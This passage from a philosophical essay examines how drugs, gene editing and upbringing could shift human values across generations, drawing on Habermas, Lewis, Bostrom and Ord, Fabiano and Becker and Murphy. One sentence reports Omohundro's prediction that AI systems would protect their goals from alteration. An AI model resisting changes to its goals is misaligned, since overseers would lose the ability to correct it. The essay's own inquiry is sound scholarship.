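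The philosopher Jürgen Habermas describes how such a boundary might move in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, an essay in his book *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). A country might first let parents test embryos for a few severe hereditary diseases. By the same reasoning, it could then let doctors correct the genes that cause them. After that it would need a sharp line between preventing illness and improving people, and Habermas points out that none exists.

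A ban would also need public support for as long as it lasted. Any generation could repeal it, so its supporters would have to raise children who disapproved of the technologies. Protecting preferences from technology would therefore mean shaping them through upbringing for centuries. A ban on modifying brains or genes also wouldn't stop other technologies from changing preferences, as the plough changed ideas about women.

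A ban may still be a good idea because it could protect people from some of the most powerful influences on what they want, even though it would leave many others in place.

### Keeping human biology as it is

Another policy would permit any amount of teaching and persuasion but leave human biology unmodified. This would preserve the instincts that draw each new generation back towards food, family and status. It may be the most stable of the seven policies if the genes behind those instincts have changed little since the species appeared about 300,000 years ago.

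A population's genes change even if nobody edits them. Some people have more children than others, and caesarean sections save babies whose heads are too large for a vaginal birth. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) lists several ways parents already influence what kinds of people there will be, including their choice of partner, the age at which they have children and the mother's diet in pregnancy. To keep the gene pool exactly as it was when scientists first sequenced the human genome, a government would have to control who had children or edit embryos to undo natural changes.

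The policy would preserve the pull towards cruelty as well as towards family. Bostrom and Ord note that evolution may have favoured cheating and plunder, since these could help people leave descendants.

### Preserving or averaging values

People could try to protect values directly, rather than protecting brains or genes. They might pick a date, such as the year before a powerful technology arrives, record what everyone valued then, and treat that record as binding. Much of the criticism of such schemes comes from writers on artificial intelligence, who have had to ask what a machine built to serve human values should do if it could also change those values.

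A record of people's current preferences would offer little guidance on later inventions. People who have never met an uploaded mind have given little thought to what anyone would owe it. The record would also preserve the prejudices of its time. If Europeans had fixed their values in 1750, they would have kept slavery, and people today may be making a mistake of similar size.

Using the values of everyone who has ever lived would make the choice of date less arbitrary. But only about one in fourteen of those people is alive now, so the result would mostly reflect people who lived before modern science. Many of them, such as the hunters of Ice Age North America, had values that nobody could discover.

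Keeping values as they were at a chosen date would also take constant work. As each new generation began to differ from the record, schools, laws or drugs would have to bring its values back in line. This could easily be the most intrusive of the seven policies, and if it succeeded, it would be value lock-in.

Averaging values over a long period sounds gentler, but it only slows drift down. Suppose each generation raises its children towards the average forgivingness of the last ten generations, including its own, and a drug then adds 0.1 units. As before, one unit is the standard deviation among people today. If the average covers N generations, the long-run speed of change is:

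change per generation = 2 × step ÷ (N + 1)

With a step of 0.1 and N equal to 10, this comes to about 0.018 units per generation. The society moves about 1.9 units in 100 generations instead of 10 units, and about 18 units in 1,000 generations instead of 100 units. The drift still has no limit, because the average moves with the people. Only a pull towards a fixed point can limit it, which brings back the problem of choosing that point, whether a date or something else.

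The average of human preferences also depends on who exists. Suppose a few per cent of people are callous, mainly for genetic reasons, and parents use gene editing to avoid having callous children. Most people would welcome the kinder average, but any majority could use the same method to remove a minority's values from the average.

### What people would have wanted otherwise

A more sophisticated policy is to follow what people would have wanted if the technology had not influenced them. This is often sensible over short periods, and researchers can sometimes measure those preferences by comparing patients on a drug with similar patients on a placebo.

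After several generations, there is no comparable society without the technology to survey. Researchers could only imagine one, and its values would depend on why it lacked the technology. A society that banned the technology out of unusual caution would differ from the real one in other ways too. A society that never discovered it might have taken a different path in science and medicine.

Small differences can also grow over time, which is why meteorologists can describe the climate but cannot forecast the weather on a particular day next year. Similarly, the best possible forecast of a society's values a century from now might be a wide range of outcomes. Someone would then have to choose one or decide how to combine them.

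It is hard to let people use a technology while removing its influence on their values, because the two quickly become entangled. Chess programs are very simple compared with anything that could redesign a mind, yet they have already changed how people play chess and what they think of the game. There is no longer a set of human attitudes to chess that the programs have not influenced.

A more basic problem than these practical ones is that people do not have a set of true values that would appear if everyone stopped interfering. Genes and upbringing produce values together, and every child has some upbringing. We can rule out methods that plainly damage people, such as lying to them, terrifying them with threats of eternal torture or getting them addicted to something, but a huge number of decent upbringings remain, and they produce adults who want different things.

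The closest thing to a natural upbringing might be life in a band of African hunter-gatherers, which is roughly the life humans evolved for. But hunter-gatherer cultures vary a great deal, so this would not give a single answer either. Such an upbringing would also prepare someone poorly for deciding whether to allow embryo selection. So whoever chooses which upbringing to imagine makes much of the decision that the method was meant to avoid.

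### Individual choice and competition

A considerable advantage of letting each adult decide whether to modify her own preferences is that nobody would need to settle what humanity as a whole should want. But people make these decisions with preferences that their surroundings have already shaped, as the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger stress in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*.

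Frischmann and Selinger adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked and asked whether they would plug themselves in. In their version, no one has to plug in, because companies spend decades linking sensors and automated systems until these cover the Earth and make everyone as happy as possible at the lowest cost. The cheapest method might be to make people want less. If the companies moved slowly enough, people could come to accept each extension of the system.

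Frischmann and Selinger suspect that few people would choose to build such a world. When they asked the philosopher Peter Singer, he replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy. Frischmann and Selinger accept that people learned to value freedom from earlier generations, but deny the sceptic's possible conclusion that this discredits their dislike of the idea. They are right, because people also learn arithmetic from earlier generations, and that is no reason to doubt it.

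Frischmann and Selinger propose creating places and times in which people are free from this kind of influence, which they call "freedom to be off". This would give people more choice, but it isn't neutral, because it rests on the view that free will matters even when it does not make people happier. They say they would oppose the machine even if most people voted for it.

It is also misleading to call parents' decisions about their children's genes individual choice. Habermas uses "liberal eugenics" to mean a system that leaves the goals of genetic intervention to the preferences of buyers in a market. Levy, in a review of *The Future of Human Nature*, likewise treats leaving the matter to individuals as leaving it to the market. If most parents at a school had paid for calmer children, the others might feel obliged to do the same, and a firm that sold the treatment would have a strong incentive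 to encourage them.

Letting competition decide would spread whichever preferences helped people earn, fight or reproduce. Its main attraction is that no central planner could impose a single mistake on everyone. But people would still write the laws on property, patents and war that determined what counted as winning, so the outcome would depend on human choices.

### Lewis on power over later generations

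In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis argued that phrases like "man's conquest of nature" obscure who holds the power. A passenger who buys a plane ticket has not gained the power of flight, because other people can refuse to sell her a ticket and can use planes to bomb her. Contraception gives living people power over people who do not yet exist. If the living used it for selective breeding, they would make later generations into what they happened to prefer, and those generations would have no say.

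Lewis then extended this argument to the whole life of the species. Each generation has some power over the next and resists the generations before it. He imagined one age that threw off tradition and learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Those descendants might have better machines, but that age would already have determined how they would want to use them. The last people would have the least power, because their predecessors would have shaped them most thoroughly and they would have hardly anyone left to influence.

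Teachers have always tried to mould the young, but Lewis thought the new situation would differ in two ways. Older methods did not work very well, and he was grateful that real mothers, nurses and children had stubbornly resisted them. Older teachers also believed that the morality they taught applied to themselves. He argued that a group that came to see all moral feeling as something to manufacture would have no standard left for deciding which feelings to manufacture, and its members would end up following their own strongest impulses.

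Lewis would need a further argument to show that technology always puts its users outside the moral tradition. The woman who first took the forgiveness drug did so because she thought forgiveness was good, so she had not abandoned morality. Lewis himself allowed that people can develop a moral tradition from within, as a great poet changes a language he loves. He could still object to how far her descendants took the change.

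His point about time is stronger, though it depends on later people being unable or unwilling to undo what earlier ones did. The woman's grandchildren could stop taking the drug, so technically they have as much power over their own minds as she had over hers. Her power over them lasts only if the drug, or the upbringing that came with it, leaves them not wanting to stop.

The argument also applies to people who want to prevent change. A generation that made its values permanent would dominate every later generation, like the age Lewis feared. Its motive might be respect for tradition, but its descendants would have no more say than if it had redesigned them.

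### Habermas on designed children

Habermas is concerned more with how designed people would see themselves than with a ruling group. People usually distinguish what has grown from what someone has made. A child's genes come from a chance combination of her parents' genes, so no other person chose them. Habermas thinks this matters because people need to regard themselves as the authors of their own lives, and to regard each other as equals. Someone who learned that her parents had programmed her traits might feel less free to choose her own way of life. She could also never have an equal relationship with the people who had designed her.

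Habermas therefore takes seriously a proposed right to "a genetic inheritance immune from artificial intervention", which would still allow the prevention of severe disease. According to Mary Varney Rorty's summary of the book, he worries that genetic intervention would indirectly weaken some of the assumptions on which a person's civic freedom rests, though he does not think it would necessarily threaten that freedom directly.

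One objection is that nobody's nature develops on its own. *The "Future of human nature" according to Habermas* argues that culture has long formed both people's bodies and their social selves, so the line between what is grown and what is made has already vanished. Parents choose a child's language, religion, diet and school without her consent, and these choices can affect her preferences far more than embryo selection could today.

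A defender of Habermas can reply that a girl can argue with her parents about how they raised her and reject much of it as an adult, but argument cannot change her genes. The difference is real but only one of degree, since a woman whose parents selected her for a calm temperament could still decide to become a campaigner. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024), which reassesses the book after twenty years of criticism, concludes that the argument from autonomy is still promising.

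Habermas's argument also shows why the old default may be impossible to recover. He quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described the line between chance and choice as the backbone of morality. Before embryo selection, parents were not responsible for a child's inherited temperament. Once they can select it, leaving it to chance is also a choice, and an unhappy child could ask them why they made it.

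### The reversal test

People who oppose a change in human nature may be showing status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their less reliable service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service.

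Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect this bias in arguments about human enhancement. It has four steps:

1. Someone claims that raising a certain trait would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering the same trait would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If she says yes, ask her why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect that she favours the present level because it is the present level.

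The reasoning is that a trait can take many levels, and only a few of them can be better than the levels just above and below. It would be a surprising coincidence if humans were already at one of them.

The forgiveness drug is a test case. Suppose a critic says that a slightly more forgiving society would be worse, and that a slightly more vengeful one would be too. Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of answer she could give to the third step.

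Evolution may not have set forgivingness at the right level. Humans evolved in small groups without police or courts, where a reputation for revenge may have been more useful than it is now. Evolution also favoured reproduction, not happiness.

She could point to the disruption the transition would cause. Courts depend on victims to report crimes, for instance, and might have to find other ways to learn of them. Bostrom and Ord accept that such disruption sometimes justifies keeping things as they are. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. But a society goes through the disruption only once, while the benefits of a good change could last indefinitely.

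A critic of changing human values could appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected benefits, so it counts against a change only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. That reply works better for intelligence, their main example, than for values. If a rise in intelligence turned out badly, people would probably still recognise the problem and want to fix it, whereas people made more forgiving might forgive any damage that resulted and carry on. A mistake about values is therefore more likely to last, which gives the critic a reason for extra caution.

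Finally, the critic could say that morality requires people to benefit those who will exist anyway, but gives them no reason to replace those people with better ones. This answer matters most for embryo selection, because selection determines which children exist. Bostrom and Ord reply that nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to select embryos for a severe mental disability. Whatever reason the critic gives for that view may also be a reason to select in the other direction.

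They offer a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with all four answers at once. Suppose a poison in the water is going to slightly lower everyone's intelligence, so doctors give people a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this way, it is hard to see why raising it directly would have been bad.

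The answer would be less obvious if the poison had made people more vengeful and the therapy had made them more forgiving. When the poison cleared, some people would sensibly ask whether they wanted to be more forgiving than their grandparents, and whether to look for a way to reverse the therapy's effect. The test is persuasive for intelligence because almost everyone already agrees that losing it would be bad and regaining it would be good. It is much less useful when people disagree about which direction is an improvement.

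Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook a way to answer the test's challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. G. A. Cohen's conservatism also seems to provide an answer. If people have some reason to keep a valuable thing because it already exists, a change in either direction loses something, so they can oppose both changes without assuming that the status quo happens to be the best option.

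People judge a change in their values by the values they already have, which can make their present values look best. A vengeful society might object to becoming either gentler or harsher, and so might a gentle one. Each could fail the reversal test without being attached to the status quo for its own sake. This explanation does not show that either society is right, because it would hold even if both were wrong.

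Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. But in a footnote, they imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than today, and ask at which point anyone should have stopped. This is a fair challenge for intelligence, because people could judge each increase by much the same standard. But if the series changed how forgiving people were, each recovery would also change the standard they used to judge the next one, making the series another case of stepwise endorsement.

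Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to parents' influence over their children. They ask whether, if it would be bad for parents to have more control over their children's traits, it would be good for them to have less. They think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass this test, because he seems to believe that parents already exert too much control. Habermas could reply that he objects to a particular kind of control, so asking about the amount misses his point. The test works only for things that vary by degree, and the two sides disagree about whether genetic design is one of them.

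### Does every policy interfere equally?

All seven policies would influence what people want, but some could interfere much more than others, just as every diet affects a person's health but some diets are much worse than others. The fact that every policy has some influence is therefore not a reason for a government with a new drug to use it.

A government could change people's values by building a railway or by secretly putting the forgiveness drug in the water. The railway will change whom people meet, where they work and eventually what they value. But its purpose is to move people and goods, its effects on any one person's values will probably be modest, and people can move away or campaign against it. The drug is meant to change people's values. It could change them a great deal, and if it works, it will weaken people's wish to complain. Over a few years, these differences in intention,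 size of effect, reversibility and room for dissent give most people good reason to prefer the railway.

Over many centuries, intention matters less to the people who live with the results, as the plough's unplanned effects on women show. Intention can still affect how far values move, because deliberate changes are more likely than random ones to add up in one direction. But unplanned influences can also push steadily one way, so over long periods it is safer to ask which way an influence pushes than what motivated it.

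The initial size of a change can be an equally misleading guide to its long-run effect. Suppose a propaganda campaign makes a society one unit more forgiving, but a tenth of the remaining effect disappears in each generation. After twenty generations, only about 0.12 units are left. A genetic change that adds 0.02 units per generation and never fades would total 0.4 units by then, although people comparing the two policies in the first year would have worried more about the campaign.

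A reversible change in preferences stays reversible in practice only as long as someone wants to reverse it. This is also true of ordinary cultural change, since few people today would want to return to the values of 1700. But after a cultural change, inherited temperament may lead some children to want what their parents gave up. This would be less likely if the parents had also changed the genes they passed on.

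Room for dissent may last the longest, because each generation can use it again. Many descendants of plough farmers grew up with the idea that women belonged at home, and many came to reject it. They could reject it because the plough had changed customs without removing anyone's ability to resent unfair treatment. A drug that made women content with a lower status could have produced the same customs and also prevented protest.

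## How can one change of preference lead to the next and prevent its own reversal?

A change in what someone wants can lead to more change if it makes her want further change of the same kind. It can also become permanent, even when she could easily undo it, if it removes her wish to do so. Both happen in the forgiving family over many generations. Fabiano argues that technology for improving people's morals would often have both effects, and could have them within one person's life.

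### Steve's pills

Fabiano imagines a man, Steve, who thinks all violence is wrong. Steve also thinks life on Earth is worthwhile, although aggression spoils some of it. When he sees an extreme injustice, he sometimes feels an urge to use force, and he wishes he didn't. He takes a pill to make himself less aggressive.

Afterwards he thinks violence is even worse. He still occasionally wonders whether other goods could outweigh it, but he now despises such thoughts, so he takes another pill to get rid of them. Eventually he takes a pill that makes him willing to sacrifice everything else for peace. He then thinks no number of happy lives could make up for the violence in the world, and he favours human extinction. The original Steve would have refused a pill that made all these changes at once.

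The explanation depends on higher-order desires. Fabiano regards aggressiveness and co-operativeness as general dispositions that produce many particular desires in different situations, so a drug that alters one of them alters what a person wants to want. If Steve comes to care more about wanting peace, he will also see more value in strengthening that desire again. The change reinforces itself by increasing the wish for more change in the same direction. Fabiano expects the same from a drug that made people more utilitarian, or more inclined to judge acts only by how much total well-being they produce. A small dose might be an improvement, but it would make people keener on a larger one, so nobody would want to stop at a middle dose even if that might be the best place to stop.

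Separately, even a single change can be motivationally irreversible, meaning that the changed person no longer wants to undo it. Suppose Steve commits to one moderate reduction in his aggression and goes no further. His aggression had contributed to his anger at injustice, so world poverty now bothers him less and he does less about it. The original Steve would have wanted to reverse this, but the new Steve doesn't, because moral outrage seems too much like violence to him. As Fabiano notes, someone could still force Steve to go back.

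Someone who wants to go further in one direction presumably doesn't want to go back, so a self-reinforcing change of preference is also irreversible. But a change can be irreversible without being self-reinforcing, because a person may be unwilling to go back and still not want to go further.

A drug that removed Steve's violent urges without changing his opinion of violence might avoid both problems, but Fabiano thinks such a drug is implausible. He adds that it would not be deep moral enhancement anyway, because it would not change the underlying trait. He compares it to locking serial killers in a perfectly secure prison, which stops them from killing but does not make them less aggressive.

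The medical evidence supports Fabiano's argument less than this suggests. The woman with the vacuum cleaners and the woman with the electrode both gained a strong desire that they did not fully endorse. Fabiano could reply that nobody designed those treatments to alter moral traits. But his argument applies only to drugs that change higher-order desires, and it is not yet clear that any drug does so reliably.

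### Why small mistakes might matter

Steve's case supports Fabiano's broader claim that moral traits are fragile. One trait is more fragile than another if modifying it in the same way tends to produce results further from what people could reasonably have expected. A porcelain dish is more fragile than a stuffed toy in a toddler's hands, even if nobody can say how the dish will break. Known side effects don't count towards fragility, because people expect them. Fabiano thinks moral traits are more fragile than most physical or cognitive ones, partly because making individuals more co-operative could worsen conflict between groups, and partly because of the history of moral traits.

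Fabiano explains the point about history with a dog that steals a book and a wedding ring. A few weeks later, the book is chewed, muddy and stained, and explaining its condition requires a long list of accidents. The ring needs only a quick wash. A robust object can survive many accidents unmarked, so an object that bears the marks of many accidents was probably fragile. Fabiano thinks human morality resembles the book. The ability of red blood cells to carry oxygen resembles the ring, since it varies little between people and the drug EPO already enhances it. Marriage customs, by contrast, have ranged from polygamy to monogamy among people with the same oxytocin receptor.

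The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a marriage custom is a social rule and a receptor is a part of the body. The history also shows that moral traits have changed easily, but not that the changes were bad. Unexpected results can be welcome, as Bostrom and Ord pointed out about uncertainty in general. Feedback therefore matters a great deal to the argument. If people could notice a mistake and correct it, a fragile trait would only require more careful experiments. Fabiano thinks they often couldn't, because the mistake would amplify itself or become irreversible by removing the wish to fix it.

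The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that living things are far sturdier than this. Organisms often have several ways to perform the same function, their parts are fairly independent, and many small genetic changes have no effect on the body. Fabiano replies that evolution produced these protections against recurring threats such as mutations and disease, so we have no reason to expect them to work against new technology. He also thinks moral traits depend on many interconnected brain systems, which makes them less independent than most other targets of enhancement.

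He concludes that any substantial modification of moral traits would be more likely to do harm than good. He still does not rule it out, because better morals might prevent a nuclear war or another catastrophe. In his doctoral thesis, *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (2018), he went further and called such enhancement "extremely desirable" if people used a form of virtue theory to guide it, which would include keeping different traits in balance.

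### The threshold between settling down and running away

Fabiano does not estimate how strongly one change encourages the next, and a simple model shows how much depends on this. The numbers are invented. Let v stand for how much a person values peace, from 0 for not at all to 1 for above everything else. Each year she takes whatever drug will bring her to the level she currently wants to have. So:

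next year's v = the level she wants now = a + b × v

The number b measures how much the level a woman wants changes when her present level changes. Suppose one woman has the rule 0.25 + 0.5v and another has −0.1 + 1.2v. Both would be content at 0.5, but they start at 0.55. The last column of the table follows a third woman, who has the same rule as the second but starts slightly below 0.5.

| Year | 0.25 + 0.5v, from 0.55 | −0.1 + 1.2v, from 0.55 | −0.1 + 1.2v, from 0.45 |
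|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5125 | 0.572 | 0.428 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.414 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 13 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |

When b is 0.5, the distance from 0.5 halves every year, so 0.5 is an attractor. When b is 1.2, the distance grows by a fifth every year, and 0.5 becomes a threshold. Anyone who starts above it ends at 1, and anyone who starts below it ends at 0. A woman who started at 0.501 would reach 1 in 35 years, but she would hardly notice any change for the first ten.

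The extremes are stable because people who reach them would go further if they could. At level 1, the rule gives a desired level of 1.1, which is impossible, so she stays at 1. If an illness reduced her to 0.9, she would want 0.98, and within two years she would be back at the maximum. She would begin to drift towards 0 only if something pushed her below 0.5.

The argument about Steve has a gap. Under both of the model's rules, a person who values peace more also wants to value it more than she otherwise would have. At 0.55 the first woman wants a level of 0.525, whereas at 0.5 she would have wanted 0.5. But 0.525 is below her current level, so she moves back. A change in values can therefore raise the level someone wants without starting a runaway series. The series starts only if the level she wants rises by more than her actual level did, which requires b to be greater than 1.

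If b is exactly 1, two other things can happen. A woman who always wants to be exactly as she is will stay wherever a drug puts her, so she won't reverse the change, but it won't lead to another. A woman who always wants to be 0.02 higher will reach the maximum within 50 years from any starting point, although her wish for more never grows stronger. The forgiving family may be more like this second woman.

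This b resembles k, the share of a society's deviation that carries over to its next generation. Shared biology helped to keep k below 1, but here people choose their own next level, so nothing guarantees that b will stay below 1. The value of b for a real drug and moral trait is unknown, and it probably varies from person to person.

### Addiction as a comparison

Addiction gives some idea of how such loops work in practice. The economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, tried to explain it without assuming that addicts are irrational or that their underlying preferences change. In their model, past use of a drug builds up a stock of experience, and that stock affects how much a person wants the drug now:

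change in stock = current use − δ × stock

The number δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. A good is potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads her to use more later. In Becker and Murphy's model, the user takes future harm into account and chooses the plan that is best for her overall. People who care less about the future are therefore more likely to become addicted to harmful things. Becker and Murphy also apply the model to good habits, such as jogging and religious practice, so a self-reinforcing desire need not be bad.

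A strongly addictive good creates a threshold like the one in the table. Use rises over time above the threshold and falls to nothing below it. If the effect of past use weakens as the stock grows, use eventually settles at a stable high level. Few people then stay at a low level for long. Becker and Murphy point to cigarettes and cocaine, which people tend either to avoid or to use heavily, and contrast them with alcohol, which many people drink in moderation.

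A temporary event can therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose a soldier's heroin habit has strength v one year and −0.1 + 1.2v the next, and he starts at 0.45. In peacetime he would gradually give it up. A stressful year at war adds 0.1, so he ends that year at 0.54 instead of 0.44. After he comes home, his habit grows to 0.548 and then 0.558, although the stress has gone. Becker and Murphy use their own model to explain why some Americans who became addicted in Vietnam stayed addicted. They also report that most of the addicted veterans gave up drugs after returning home. Both outcomes fit the model if the two groups were on different sides of a threshold, but this is a weak test unless the threshold can be identified beforehand.

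Their evidence that addicts look ahead comes mainly from smoking. They cite an estimate that Americans were smoking 34 per cent fewer cigarettes per person eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, though smoking-related diseases were decades away for most of them. These declines are good evidence that smokers don't ignore the future completely. They don't show that smokers plan consistently, because people who struggle with self-control might also smoke less after learning that cigarettes could kill them.

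Later research gives the theory partial support. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* tested the model on demand for cigarettes and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others. In *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, Smith and Tasnádi (2005) reviewed research on how opiates act on the brains of mammals. They concluded that the research supported the idea that past use increases present desire, but that cues, attention and self-control also matter. A rival theory holds that people give far too much weight to immediate rewards and later regret it. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* notes that patterns of use differ greatly between substances. Caffeine users tend to use it steadily and don't enter detox programmes, while cocaine users often binge and many go to rehab several times. The evidence for a loop between past use and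 present desire is therefore much stronger than the evidence that addicts follow a rational plan.

The comparison helps Fabiano by showing that loops and thresholds are plausible for appetites, but it does not show that values behave the same way. Many smokers want to quit, and some succeed when cigarettes become expensive or a doctor frightens them. On Becker and Murphy's theory, strong addictions end abruptly, when a person decides that the long-term benefit of stopping outweighs the short-term pain. Steve feels no such wish to stop, because the standard he would use to decide has changed along with his desires.

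Ordinary personality also shows little sign of a runaway process. Most people score near the middle on tests of traits such as agreeableness. If many were on loops like the second woman's, they should cluster at the extremes, as heavy smokers and non-smokers do. This is only mildly reassuring, because people cannot yet set their traits to whatever level they want.

### Would people see it coming?

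Someone who foresaw this series of changes could refuse the first one. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) gives the example of Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it.

The same reasoning applies to most goals because, as Fabiano observes, a goal is unlikely to be achieved once nobody holds it. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used a similar argument to predict that AI systems would protect their goals from alteration. Humans do so less consistently, and sometimes try to acquire new values, as Ammann's examples of aspiration show. But few would knowingly take a drug that made them despise everything they love.

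This reluctance can protect a person's values before a change, but afterwards it protects the new values, which makes the change hard to reverse. Gandhi, as a pacifist, would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder. If someone slipped him the pill, he would then have the same kind of reason to refuse the antidote.

It also works less well when the steps are small. Alexander next supposes that Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. This seems a good bargain, since he would still be extremely peaceful and could give the money to charity. He might decide to take five such pills and then stop. But after five pills, he would have only 95 per cent of his original reluctance and would be comfortable with 90 per cent. If each pill removes 1 per cent of the original amount, twenty rounds of five pills would leave him with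 a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to murder.

Gandhi could avoid this by treating the first pill as a decision about all hundred. If he expects each later self to take five more, his choice is between taking no pills and becoming a murderer, and he should refuse. This requires him to predict his later selves accurately. Research on the "end of history illusion" suggests that people often underestimate how much they will change, so a real person might easily believe she would stop after five.

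Steve is in a worse position than Gandhi in one respect. Gandhi knows that every pill makes him worse by his own standards, so he needs a bribe to take it. Steve pays for his pills himself because he approves of the direction in which they change him, and he would object only to how far they eventually take him. The danger is therefore easier to miss when a drug strengthens a good trait than when it weakens one.

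People may also accept a change even when they foresee its effects. Becker and Murphy's addict can know what his habit will do to him and still begin it, because he is under great stress or cares little about his later years. A severely lonely man might similarly accept a drug that made him love everyone equally, knowing that it would eventually make him indifferent to his own children.

### Might the later selves be right?

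*Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the use of such arguments in philosophy, notes that people frequently dismiss them as weak or fallacious. The most common type is a prediction that if people do one thing, something much worse will eventually follow. Its strength therefore depends partly on how likely the first step is to lead to the worse outcome.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas raises a different problem, which remains even if the prediction is correct. If taking a mild step now would lead people to take an extreme step later, they would probably do so because they sincerely thought it was right. They would also have seen the mild step's effects and heard more arguments about it, so they might be better judges than people today. Their willingness to take the extreme step is then some evidence that it is a good idea, which weakens the case against taking the mild one.

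Douglas gives the example of a Protestant preacher in the United States who opposed freeing slaves. The preacher warned that freedom might lead to black governors, legislators and judges. He was right about where abolition could lead, but the later generations who accepted those officials understood the matter better than he did. His prediction should have made him doubt his own view.

Douglas accepts that this evidence can be very weak. If people are already certain that the extreme step is terrible, as with killing patients who have not agreed to die, learning that later people would accept it should not change their minds. The evidence is also weak if the mild step corrupts people's judgement. Someone who smokes one packet of cigarettes may become a regular smoker, but his willingness to go on smoking is hardly evidence that he should, because nicotine is addictive.

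Fabiano replies that moral enhancement is like the cigarettes. Trying a mild step usually helps people judge the extreme one, but here the step changes their judgement. After several pills, Steve is a worse judge of the next one than he was before taking any. This reply is convincing for a drug that works by making other considerations seem contemptible, but less so for one that removes an existing bias, such as a pill that calms a man whose rage stopped him from listening to his opponents.

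Fabiano also says that people want to become better by their own conception of the good, not by that of their enhanced successors. On its own, this would have justified the preacher in ignoring later generations. The claim that the drug distorts judgement is the stronger part of the reply, and people could partly test it. Suppose a hundred people took the first pill and a hundred of their friends and relatives didn't. If both groups came to think after ten years that a further step would be good, their shared experience could plausibly explain the change. If only those on the drug thought so, people could reasonably suspect the drug.

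### Competing desires and satiation

Fabiano admits that Steve is an unusually simple character. Most people want many things at once, and these desires can limit each other. A woman who becomes gentler may find that she no longer stands up for her friends. Because she cares about them, she then wants less additional gentleness than before. In the model, such competing desires reduce b and can keep it below 1.

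Competing desires can stop someone from taking more of a drug only if the drug leaves those desires intact. Steve originally cared about peace, but he also cared about justice and happy lives, which gave him reasons to stop taking his pills. The pills gradually removed those reasons. Fabiano expects a similar problem whenever people can enhance competing moral traits unevenly.

A restraint on drift that weakens slowly may be especially misleading. Suppose a woman would always be content at 0.5, starts at 0.55, and has a b of 0.8 in the first year. Each year the drug also weakens her other concerns a little, which raises b by 0.05. For four years she moves back towards 0.5, reaching about 0.53. A doctor who examined her then would conclude that the drug was safe. In the fifth year b reaches 1 and she stays where she is. After that she moves away from 0.5, and in the tenth year she passes 0.55.

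A still higher desire, about what to want to want, might also slow the drift. Even if a drug made someone more eager to be co-operative, she might disapprove of that eagerness and refuse the next dose. Fabiano doubts that such desires exist. He finds it hard to imagine someone who wants to desire orange juice but wishes that she did not want to desire it. But a gay man from a strict religious family may desire men, wish that he didn't, and also wish to be rid of the shame behind that wish. His views about his own higher-order desires could well affect whether he took a drug that strengthened them. Such views are a source of resistance to drift, though the drug might change them too.

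Satiation could also stop a runaway series before it reached an extreme. People who love music do not usually want to listen to it all day. Suppose the second woman in the table never wants to value peace at more than 0.8, however peaceful she becomes. Starting from 0.55, she rises to 0.8 in ten years and stays there. This is much better than ending at 1 if she still cares about other things at 0.8. But the change is no easier to undo, because satiation gives her no wish to reverse it, and she would return to 0.8 after a small push downwards.

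Sometimes opposing forces produce cycles instead. Becker and Murphy explain binge eating by supposing that eating builds up both an appetite for more food and body weight. Appetite grows and fades quickly, while weight changes slowly and discourages eating. A person eats more and more until her weight makes her cut back, and her appetite then fades. She eats little until she has lost enough weight, and the cycle begins again. A moral drug whose social harms build up slowly might work similarly. Steve could become steadily gentler for years, suffer from being unable to defend anyone, and then want some of his aggression back, but only if he still saw being unable to defend people as bad.

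### Commitments to stop

Instead of refusing every pill or taking them all, Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five. If he did not trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander uses "Schelling point" to mean an arbitrary point that acquires special value as a dividing line. He calls it a Schelling fence when people credibly commit in advance to defending it, as Gandhi does here.

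He gives the example of someone who is playing a computer game and has work in the morning. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless, and at ten past they seem harmless again, so the player continues until sunrise. If the player decided earlier in the evening to stop at midnight, he can see the choice as one between stopping now and probably playing all night. A round number helps because 12.10 doesn't stand out as a limit and would be easy to replace with 12.20.

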